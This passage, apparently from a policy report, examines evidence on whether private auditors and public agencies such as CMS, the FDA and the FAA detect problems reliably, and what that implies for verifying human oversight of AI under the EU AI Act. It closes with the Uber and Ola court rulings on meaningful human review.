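The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditor and who paid at the same time, so its results don't separate the two effects. Studies of other markets give some idea of how much each matters, although none of them assigned auditors at random.

In New York State, drivers take their cars to private garages for emissions tests. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the data for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013). Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. Most garages also do repairs, which are worth far more than the test fee, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

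Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, the garage was passing about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times this effect.

Busy areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. They found three:

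- Competitors nearby did not raise pass rates at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These garages had no customers to lose.
- Competition had little effect on owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch garages.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars built up to 2000, but hardly at all for newer ones, whose tests were harder to manipulate.

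The difference between older and newer cars came from the test's limit on incomplete computer self-checks, which was two for older cars and one for newer cars. The inspector reads fault codes from the car's computer, but a mechanic can erase them just beforehand, which leaves some self-checks incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. In a separate study that Bennett and colleagues cite, researchers erased the codes of failing cars, and half of those cars could then pass when the limit was two. Reducing the limit to one halved the scope for fraud. An honest inspector who didn't know about the erased codes would have passed those cars too.

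A fixed fee doesn't prevent leniency if the customer can still choose the checker, but the effect of each competitor was small. Earlier studies of older emissions tests estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed because of fraud. Local competition on the scale that Bennett and colleagues measured would explain only part of that, since even a garage with no rival nearby has reasons to please its customers.

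New garages responded about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones did. This could matter for AI, where most auditors will be new and looking for their first clients.

Stricter limits don't necessarily solve the problem. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. If inspectors can adjust the results, they may just adjust them more when the standard is tougher.

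### Factory audits and who pays for them

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses data from one of the world's largest supplier-auditing firms, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries.

In these data, the brand nearly always decided which factories the auditors visited and who paid for the audit, so the researchers could study payment in a setting where the factory usually had little say over the audit. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between good and bad factories can't explain the gap. But nobody re-inspected the factories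 to check the audits, and the researchers couldn't tell how many violations the auditors missed in either case.

The auditors' skills and backgrounds mattered about as much as money:

| Compared with otherwise similar audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female, not all male | 6% more |
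| The team was mixed, not all male | 7% more |
| The team's best-trained member had taken seven more courses | about one more per audit |

More experienced teams also found more violations, although each extra year of experience helped less. Surprise visits found only about 0.2 more violations per audit, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even an auditor with no financial ties to the provider could therefore miss a lot. Skill may matter more in checking human oversight than in checking factories, because a locked fire exit is easier to spot than a radiologist who has stopped paying attention.

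Auditors can miss obvious violations too. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a well-known standard for working conditions. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. The standard prohibited both, but the auditors may have been careless or dishonest, or the factory may have unlocked the exits for their visit.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

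Rating agencies assess how likely companies are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

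While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect higher fees from the issuer or because the bond was riskier. The fees explain this pattern better than the possibility that S&P was only correcting ratings that had been too strict.

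Competition seems to make the problem worse here too. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report by the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that the present system of having issuers pay for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. This shows that the ratings contained useful information. But an agency could rank every bond correctly and still rate all of them too generously. A certificate is even more exposed to this problem, because it usually records only that a product passed.

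Having the users of a rating pay for it also carries risks. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, examined Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they benefit from a generous rating too. Hospitals might have a similar motive if they, rather than the software company, paid to have the scan reader checked. A hospital that has already bought the system and planned its staffing around it would probably prefer not to hear that its radiologists miss half the errors.

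### When does leniency pay?

In a simple model of these pressures, an auditor has concluded that human oversight of a system doesn't work. If the auditor refuses a certificate, there is a 50% chance of losing a client worth €1 million in future fees, an average loss of €500,000. If the auditor issues the certificate anyway and someone finds out, the auditor loses €20 million in damages and lost business.

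Let *q* be the chance of losing the client, *V* the client's value, *p* the chance of being caught and *L* the loss if caught. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient if:

*p* × *L* < *q* × *V*

The break-even point is *p* = *qV*/*L*, which is €500,000 divided by €20 million, or 2.5%.

| Chance of being caught | Expected cost of leniency | Expected cost of honesty | Cheaper choice |
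|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €400,000 | €500,000 | Leniency |
| 2.5% | €500,000 | €500,000 | Neither |
| 5% | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | Honesty |

The figures are invented, but the model shows what different reforms would do. If someone other than the checked firm assigned the auditor, and the chance of losing the client fell to 5%, honesty would cost the auditor only €50,000 on average. Any chance of being caught above 0.25% would then be enough to make honesty the better choice financially. Back-checks would instead raise the chance of being caught.

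Leniency is more attractive when an honest audit costs more to carry out, as it did in Gujarat. If a proper test with seeded errors costs €100,000 more than reading the provider's documents, the break-even chance of being caught rises to 3%. Penalties can also take a long time to arrive, as they did for TÜV, which makes them weaker deterrents. An auditor who discounts the future at 5% a year would treat a €20 million loss in ten years as a loss of about €12.3 million today. Even without the extra cost of testing, that auditor would be lenient unless the chance of being caught was above about 4%.

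New York's garages give a rough idea of how often regulators impose serious penalties. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover. It revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109, a total of about 1.5% of the garages that Bennett and colleagues studied. The risk for a dishonest garage must have been higher, because the garages studied include honest ones. Garages continued to be lenient even though the regulator was active.

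Real auditors are not always so calculating. Some would refuse to issue a bad certificate whatever the consequences, while others may become lenient without noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors find it impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. A larger fine would do little to deter an auditor who believes the client is doing well.

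### Why a bad audit of human oversight would be hard to detect

Someone who wanted to prove that an auditor had wrongly approved the scan reader's human oversight would have to get through several steps:

1. notice that a patient came to harm;
2. trace the harm to a wrong output that a radiologist accepted;
3. show that oversight was already failing when the auditor checked it, and that this wasn't one person's mistake on one bad day;
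4. show that a competent auditor would have noticed.

If each step succeeded 40% of the time once the previous one had, the chance of completing all four would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, which is almost exactly the model's break-even point. The real probabilities are unknown, but 40% seems high for the first step in hiring, where rejected applicants rarely learn that anything went wrong.

Back-checks could avoid this chain by testing the auditor's work without waiting for harm. However, they would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure dust from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Article 14 sets no such limit. If an auditor reports only that oversight is "effective", a second team might disagree but couldn't easily prove the report false. It could test a more specific claim, such as that radiologists caught 80% of seeded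 errors.

Even then, the second team would need a large enough test. Say the auditor reports a detection rate of 80% from 40 seeded errors, and the back-check finds 65% from another 40. The margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so the 15-point gap could be chance. With 370 errors in each test, the margin would be about 6 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that something was wrong. The auditor still might not be at fault, because the hospital could have changed its software, staff or workload between the tests. Back-checking within days, as the colleges did in Gujarat, leaves less time for such changes.

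### What can keep a paid auditor honest?

An auditor paid by the firm it checks can still be accurate, because a reputation for honesty can be valuable. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat's old system. They also suggest that reputation works better when a few large audit firms dominate a market, since each has more to lose. But they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States haven't kept reports reliable without public supervision.

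Kosher certification is probably the best-known success of client-paid checking. In *Kosher* (2013), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton describes how certification in the United States went from widespread fraud in the early twentieth century to a private system that consumers trust. Food companies choose and pay the agencies that certify them, just as PIP chose and paid TÜV. But the agencies' business depends on their reputation with observant customers, who watch closely and share news of mistakes. Agencies also watch each other, because a product certified by one often contains ingredients certified by another. Many of the people involved also see the work as a religious duty. Lytton's case rests more on history and on how the industry works than on a measured rate of false certificates, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. It does show that certifiers paid by the firms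 they check can still have strong reasons to be strict.

Few of those reasons apply to human oversight of AI. Patients don't choose a hospital based on who certified the AI that reads its scans, and most job applicants don't know which ranking tool an employer uses. Hospitals could act as the attentive customers by refusing certificates from agencies with a poor record, but they would need to know which certificates had turned out to be wrong.

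Supervising auditors can help where customers can't judge them. After accounting scandals, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under a non-profit board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may audit these companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine the auditors, but the companies still hire and pay them.

Some foreign governments didn't let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States according to whether the PCAOB could inspect them. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive, and they reported a larger number of serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation.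 Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, and a warning isn't necessarily correct. But the results suggest that auditors can become stricter when an outside body may examine their files, even if their clients still pay them.

The board's inspectors can learn a lot from files because financial audits produce detailed records of what the auditor examined. If the file on a scan reader held only a completed checklist, an inspector could confirm that the auditor had followed the procedure, but not that the radiologists were catching errors.

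## Do public agencies check better when they do the work themselves?

Instead of supervising a paid auditor, a government could send its own inspectors to the hospital. They wouldn't depend on the hospital for future business, and they could enter the reading room without an invitation, but it's unclear whether they would find more problems. Hospital inspection in the United States is a fairer comparison than Europe's notified bodies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can't settle the question because they applied different rules.

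### Two ways to inspect a hospital

A US hospital that wants payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, must meet federal safety and quality conditions. It can pay a private accreditor to inspect it, as most hospitals do, or have a state agency do it. One accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the market.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared how patients fared under the two arrangements, using 4.2 million admissions to 4,400 hospitals.

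| | Private accreditor | State agency |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings passed the researchers' tests for statistical significance, and they point in opposite directions. The gap in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, which missed the researchers' threshold of 0.0125. They had divided the usual 0.05 by four because they were testing four main outcomes.

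These results provide no evidence that public inspection makes hospitals safer, but they are a weak test of the inspectors. Hospitals choose who inspects them, and those that chose state inspectors were smaller, more rural and less likely to have an intensive care unit. The researchers adjusted for size and location, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways they couldn't measure. Both kinds of inspector also look mainly at staffing, policies and procedures, which are only some of the things that affect whether patients survive.

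The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini (2019) made a similar criticism, arguing that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited 170 published analyses, 79% of which favoured accreditation or certification. That figure concerns whether accreditation helps at all, so it doesn't show whether private accreditors inspect better or worse than the state.

### The same hospital, inspected twice

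A more direct test is to have public inspectors and private accreditors inspect the same hospital. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has arranged this for decades. State inspectors visit a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection, without knowing what the accreditor found. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives the latest results. The second column covers only five months because CMS suspended the visits when the pandemic began.

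| | Fiscal year 2019 | October 2019 to early March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inspected twice | 99 | 40 |
| State inspectors found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| The accreditor had missed at least one of these | 42 | 18 |

CMS divides the last row by the first to get a "disparity rate" of 42% for 2019 and 45% for 2020. This rate understates how often accreditors miss serious deficiencies, because it includes hospitals that had none. In 60 of the 67 hospitals (90%) where the state found serious deficiencies, accreditors had missed at least some of them.

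CMS warns that a high disparity rate doesn't necessarily mean an accreditor did poor work. Some problems may have appeared after the accreditor left. If the state finds three serious deficiencies and the accreditor found only two of them, the whole inspection counts as a miss. The rate also leaves out anything only the accreditor found.

Even two equally good inspectors would often disagree. Suppose each hospital has one serious problem, and each inspector has a 60% chance of noticing it. The accreditor would then miss 40% of the problems that the state found. With three problems per hospital, the accreditor would miss at least one of the state's findings in about 60% of the hospitals where the state found any. For the miss rate to reach 90% in either example, equally good inspectors would each have to notice only about one problem in ten. So unless hospitals typically have many serious problems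 at once, either the accreditors found less than the state or both missed most of the problems.

The gap dates back to at least the early 2000s. GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, covered 500 hospitals that state inspectors visited between 2000 and 2002, after the Joint Commission had inspected them. The state inspectors found deficiencies in 157, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems in most of those.

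The accreditors' fees may be to blame, and Lam and colleagues note that accreditors also advise hospitals on how to prepare for inspections. But state inspectors on a repeat visit may also be stricter than usual because they know that they are checking someone else's work. Nobody sends a second team to check the state's routine inspections in the same way.

CMS also scored accreditors on their reporting, such as whether they sent results on time and filled in their letters correctly. Accreditors' average scores from 2017 to 2019 on the measures CMS dropped in 2020 were all at least 85%, and mostly above 90%. CMS recognised that these measures were administrative and didn't assess how well accreditors inspected hospitals. A regulator could easily make the same mistake with AI by recording whether an auditor filed its report on the scan reader but never testing whether the report was true.

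CMS has since added a second method, which it expects to use less often than repeat inspections. Federal contractors watch the accreditor's team at work instead of doing their own inspection, according to The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates*. This can reveal inspectors who don't know what to look for. It is less likely to catch lenient ones, who will presumably be careful while being watched, and it doesn't produce a second set of findings to compare with the first.

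### Outside reviewers at the FDA

The FDA lets private firms do part of its review work. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers of some lower-risk medical devices have been able to send their applications to an FDA-approved outside reviewer. The reviewer applies the FDA's criteria and recommends a decision, but the FDA makes the final decision.

Few manufacturers use this option. FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) counts 67 such applications in fiscal year 2025, about 1.6% of the 4,151 total for that type of application given in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Two outside firms reviewed nearly all of the 67.

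Between October 2022 and March 2026, 233 of these applications reached a final outcome. The outside reviewers had recommended clearance for all of them. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine, and most of the other 21 were withdrawn. The FDA also sent 64 requests for more information.

Outside reviewers may never recommend refusal because manufacturers correct problems during the review or give up before the file reaches the FDA. Leniency is another possible explanation, especially when the manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer. In the cases it decided, the FDA agreed with the reviewer 96% of the time, but it had already seen the reviewer's recommendation.

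The FDA has often repeated the outside reviewers' work. In a 2018 plan to end this, it said that re-review had been routine for many types of device. It aimed for at least 85% of applications to need no substantive re-review by the end of fiscal year 2021. The FDA's November 2025 minutes of a meeting with industry still listed routine re-review as one of the programme's two main problems (FDA, 2025). The other was that each review firm saw too few devices of any one kind to become good at assessing them.

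The FDA attributed the weak reviews mostly to gaps in competence. Its own staff can look up confidential records of earlier devices, take internal courses and ask experienced colleagues for help. Outside reviewers can do much less of this. A central agency would have a similar advantage with AI if it saw hundreds of oversight tests while each private auditor saw a handful. It would have to collect those tests first, and no regulator yet has a large file of measured detection rates to learn from.

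The 2018 plan also describes a sensible way to decide how many reviews the FDA should repeat. The FDA would re-review all of a new reviewer's early cases. If the reviews were good enough, it would accept a set number without re-review before auditing another, and increase that number as the reviewer's record improved. After a bad result, it would return to re-reviewing every case. This takes less work than repeating every review, but it only works if reviewers have enough cases to build a record.

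### How the FDA would assess a scan reader

Most devices that need the FDA's permission get it through a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of US law. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must raise no new questions about safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one.

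When the FDA clears a device by comparing it with an older one, the device can pass without direct proof that it improves patients' health. Kramer, Tan and colleagues (2013) note in *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices* that this procedure rarely requires new clinical data. Manufacturers can also cite an older device that was itself cleared this way. In 2018 the FDA created a new category of device when it authorised software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes. Software that flags brain bleeds has since entered the market through the same category.

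RAPS (2023) reported that manufacturers later recalled about 11% of the 35,176 devices cleared this way between 2003 and 2018, counting only high-risk and moderate-risk recalls. One of the studies behind that report, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, found more recalls among devices whose applications cited a larger number of earlier devices. This may be because complicated devices go wrong more often and their applications cite more earlier devices.

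Requiring more evidence doesn't prevent recalls either. The highest-risk devices usually need clinical trials, but *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research in which more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had serious recalls. The researchers found no consistent features that would have identified those devices in advance. This suggests that no checker can rely on a single assessment before sale. The figure doesn't show that the FDA's reviewers were careless, because these devices are dangerous to begin with.

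What the FDA asks about the device's users matters more for human oversight. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the agency asks manufacturers for a usability test much like the one they use in Europe, with at least 15 people from each group of users. It sets no minimum success rate. Instead, it asks manufacturers to analyse each mistake and explain whether a better design could have prevented it.

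For software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, the FDA generally also asks for a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software and the manufacturer compares their accuracy. Because the software will be wrong on some scans, the data can also be used to calculate how often radiologists catch its errors. But manufacturers' public summaries usually give only the overall accuracy, which can be high even when oversight is poor.

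Suppose a study includes 100 scans with bleeds. Without the software, the radiologists find 80. The software alone finds 90. With its help, the radiologists find 88 of the 90 bleeds it marked, but only 4 of the 10 it missed. The software may well be a success, since their overall rate rises from 80% to 92%, but they catch only 40% of the bleeds it misses. An FDA reviewer could ask for that last figure without requiring a new experiment.

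Like a notified body, though, the FDA assesses the product and doesn't control how a hospital staffs its reading room.

### How have AI devices done under FDA review?

In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 of them described only retrospective tests, which use data collected in the past. Most of the tests didn't compare doctors' performance with and without the AI. Manufacturers may have given the FDA evidence that the summaries left out, but judging by the public record, the agency mostly checked the software rather than the people working with it.

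A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* by Branden Lee and colleagues looked at 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

About 6% of the AI devices (60 of 950) were recalled, compared with 11% of devices in general, but many of the AI devices were new and had little time to fail. Most of the recalled AI devices had not gone through clinical trials, but neither had most of those that stayed on the market, so this alone doesn't show that trials would have prevented the recalls.

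Recalls are also a poor guide to human oversight. A company may recall scan-reading software that misses too many bleeds, but a recall doesn't cover radiologists who agree with the software too readily. If the software performs as its manufacturer promised but the hospital's staff miss most of its errors, the staff's failures won't appear in the FDA's recall figures.

### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

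An agency that wanted to know what happens in workplaces would have to visit them. The pollution regulator in Gujarat, which took part in the experiment on private auditors, also let researchers test the effect of more frequent government inspections. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a sample of 960 highly polluting plants, from which the researchers randomly chose 481 for extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. An environmental engineer and a scientist from the regulator carried them out.

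Duflo and colleagues reported in a 2014 working paper that the extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, and that regulators cited the plants for violations more than twice as often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the plants' compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly, although the programme would have looked like a success from its paperwork.

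The researchers think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These could get ten inspections a year, while half of the plants got less than one. Random inspections reached many plants that were only slightly over the limit, which the regulator rarely punished severely.

To estimate how much this mattered, Duflo and colleagues modelled how the regulator and the plants behaved. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate depends on the model, whereas the experiment directly measured the small rise in compliance. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring could have helped it choose inspections more effectively.

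A regulator checking human oversight of AI would find it harder to choose which cases to inspect than inspectors in Gujarat did, because failures of human oversight often leave no trace. The Gujarat inspectors could at least learn from earlier readings. Until regulators have detection rates or other useful warning signs, they may have little basis for picking the worst cases.

Random inspections would help with that problem even if they did little to change behaviour directly. If an agency tested oversight at 100 randomly chosen hospitals, it could estimate how common failure is and which features go with it. It couldn't make that estimate by visiting only suspected offenders.

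### When the agency hands the work back to the firm

An agency can have full legal responsibility for a check and still leave much of the work to the company it is checking. The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which is also a case of failed human oversight. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

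Boeing had relied on the pilots as a safeguard, assuming in its safety assessment that they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without reproducing the many other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off, so the tests were easier than the conditions pilots would face.

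A congressional committee found stronger evidence in 2020. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was responsible for certifying the aircraft. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful, and key FAA staff didn't know.

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. They are supposed to represent the agency, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

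Delegation is only part of the explanation. If FAA engineers had done all the work themselves, they might still have accepted the four-second assumption, because Boeing hadn't shown them the simulator result. But they would have had more chances to ask where the number came from. The FAA had come to depend on Boeing for both the information and much of the judgement about what it meant.

Congress responded with a law in December 2020. For critical design features of large airliners, the FAA must now review and validate the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it can delegate the related safety findings. The same rule would make sense for AI software that reads medical scans. An agency might let the provider test the software's accuracy, but it should check for itself any claim that a radiologist will notice when the software is wrong.

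### Fees and political pressure

Manufacturers also pay for part of the FDA's work, through fees they negotiate with the agency every five years. But a single manufacturer has much less power over the FDA than PIP had over TÜV Rheinland, because it can't take its fee to another agency if it dislikes a decision.

Manufacturers as a group have more influence. The fee agreements set targets for how fast the FDA must make decisions. Under the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032, the target for 510(k) decisions falls from 128 days to 112. *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety* (Reuter, 2026) reports that industry broadly supported the draft at a public meeting in August 2026, while patient groups wanted more emphasis on safety after sale. Faster decisions can benefit patients too, but an agency with targets for speed and none for finding faults will be under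 more pressure to decide quickly than to find faults.

Agency staff may also soften towards companies they hope to work for later, which is a possible route to regulatory capture. However, a former regulator's knowledge can be valuable to a company even if that regulator was strict.

Politicians can press a public agency for a particular decision. FDA reviewers repeatedly objected to Menaflex, a knee implant, before the agency cleared it in 2008. Four members of Congress from New Jersey, where the manufacturer was based, had contacted the FDA about it. After its own investigation, the agency acknowledged outside pressure and departures from its normal process. The FDA decided in 2010 that it should not have cleared the implant and withdrew the clearance, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that it had used the wrong procedure to do so. A private certifier would have had less reason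 to fear Congress, but it would have had more reason to worry about losing the manufacturer's business.

### Fewer people for more applications

Governments can also weaken a checker by cutting its staff. The FDA's device centre had 2,260 employees in 2024. Over a weekend in February 2025, the Trump administration began dismissing recent recruits, and a lawyer quoted by RAPS (2025) said 200 device staff were affected that weekend. Industry fees partly funded about half of those jobs, but this did not protect them. Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* said the cuts had reduced the teams working on AI and digital health. The FDA soon asked some of the dismissed staff to return, but others retired early or left for new jobs.

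By August 2025 the centre had lost about 22% of its staff, according to a ProPublica estimate cited by the trade publication MedTech Dive. The centre's annual report for 2025 omitted the staff total given in earlier years, and a government spokesperson didn't supply one. Meanwhile, submissions rose from 20,727 to 21,780. If the estimate is right and the centre didn't replace those who left, the workload grew from about nine submissions per employee to about twelve.

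When an agency is short of staff, the work with deadlines gets done first. The FDA said the centre had still met, or was on track to meet, 46 of 48 performance goals for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. But in October 2025 it told industry that staff had worked only on reviews for most of the year, causing "some system strain", according to National Center for Health Research's *5 topics to watch as MDUFA negotiations restart*. Lawyers and consultants interviewed for MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads* had noticed less consistent feedback on applications. They work for manufacturers and have their own interests, but their account fits the agency's.

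Future staffing is uncertain. The current fee agreement set hiring targets, such as 144 new staff in 2023, and penalties for missing them. The draft for 2028 to 2032 drops both. Instead, the FDA would have to publish staff numbers twice a year, MedTech Dive reported. Outsiders could then at least see when the centre was shrinking, which they could not see from the 2025 report.

### Competence, independence and capacity

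The evidence modestly favours agencies on competence. State inspectors found serious problems that accreditors had missed, and the FDA's staff have records and experience that its outside reviewers lack. But neither the inspectors nor the FDA's staff were checking human oversight.

Public inspectors are more independent of any single hospital or manufacturer than a checker whose client can end the contract, but less independent of ministers, legislators and industry as a whole. Pressure on a national agency could affect every product it reviews, whereas a private auditor's leniency may affect only its own clients.

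Agencies look most vulnerable on capacity. CMS stopped all repeat inspections for a time, and the FDA kept up its review speed in 2025 partly by neglecting other work. Testing how well people catch AI errors takes much longer than reading a file, and an agency under pressure could drop it while still meeting its deadlines.

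## What have regulators, courts and auditors found in algorithms already in use?

No authority has enforced the AI Act's human oversight duty yet, because it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But European courts and data protection authorities have already decided whether people really took part in decisions that companies made with algorithms. These cases bear more directly on who can verify human oversight than hospital inspections or emissions tests do.

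### When does a human reviewer count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly serious way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

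These restrictions don't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so companies have a good reason to say that one did. In their joint guidelines, the EU data protection authorities try to stop companies from using a human as a formality. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on three Dutch rulings, the guidelines require that the human's involvement be meaningful rather than symbolic, and that the human have the authority and competence to change the decision.

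This test is easier to meet than the AI Act's. A reviewer who studied every case carefully but missed most of the software's errors would probably pass it, even though that oversight would be ineffective. A company that wins an Article 22 case has therefore shown only that a person took part in the decision. A loss is stronger evidence about the quality of oversight, because a reviewer with no real influence can't correct errors.

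### Uber's two-person review

Uber accused several drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. The drivers said that software had made the decision, and Uber replied that the software had only flagged possible fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, a program applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then decided what to do. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud.

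The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* notes that both employees had to agree before Uber could close an account. Based on Uber's description, the court found that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary adds that the risk team worked in Kraków. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team ever spoke to drivers after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. Turner (2023), a lawyer who advised the drivers' side, quotes the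 court's finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible.

Both courts considered much the same arrangement. The first asked whether the review would be meaningful if it worked as Uber described, while the second wanted evidence that it worked that way. An auditor with a checklist would have been in the first court's position, and could have ticked off two reviewers, a written protocol and a requirement that the reviewers agree.

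The appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the reviewers in Kraków did more than approve everything. It didn't establish that they had approved everything, so a company with conscientious reviewers and poor records might have lost too. The interview was fairly weak evidence in Uber's favour, because it showed that someone had talked to the driver but not that anything the driver said could have changed the outcome.

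Better evidence would have been the share of fraud alerts that reviewers rejected, the time they spent on each case and the reasons they recorded. The reasoning that BDK Advokati and WageIndicator report includes none of these. A rejection rate wouldn't have shown how many innocent drivers the reviewers missed, but Uber would have found it hard to explain a rate of zero over thousands of alerts.

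### Getting the evidence out of the company

The court issued two related rulings on the same day, one on how Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets prices and calculates ratings, and the other on Ola, a rival company. The Ola drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the way Ola allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* page on that case. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions and ordered the companies to explain which factors they had considered and roughly how much weight each carried. The companies could withhold only some of the details as trade secrets.

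The drivers went to court themselves, with help from a union and from Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain data about themselves. No regulator or auditor had uncovered any of this. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the April ruling in the drivers' favour, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

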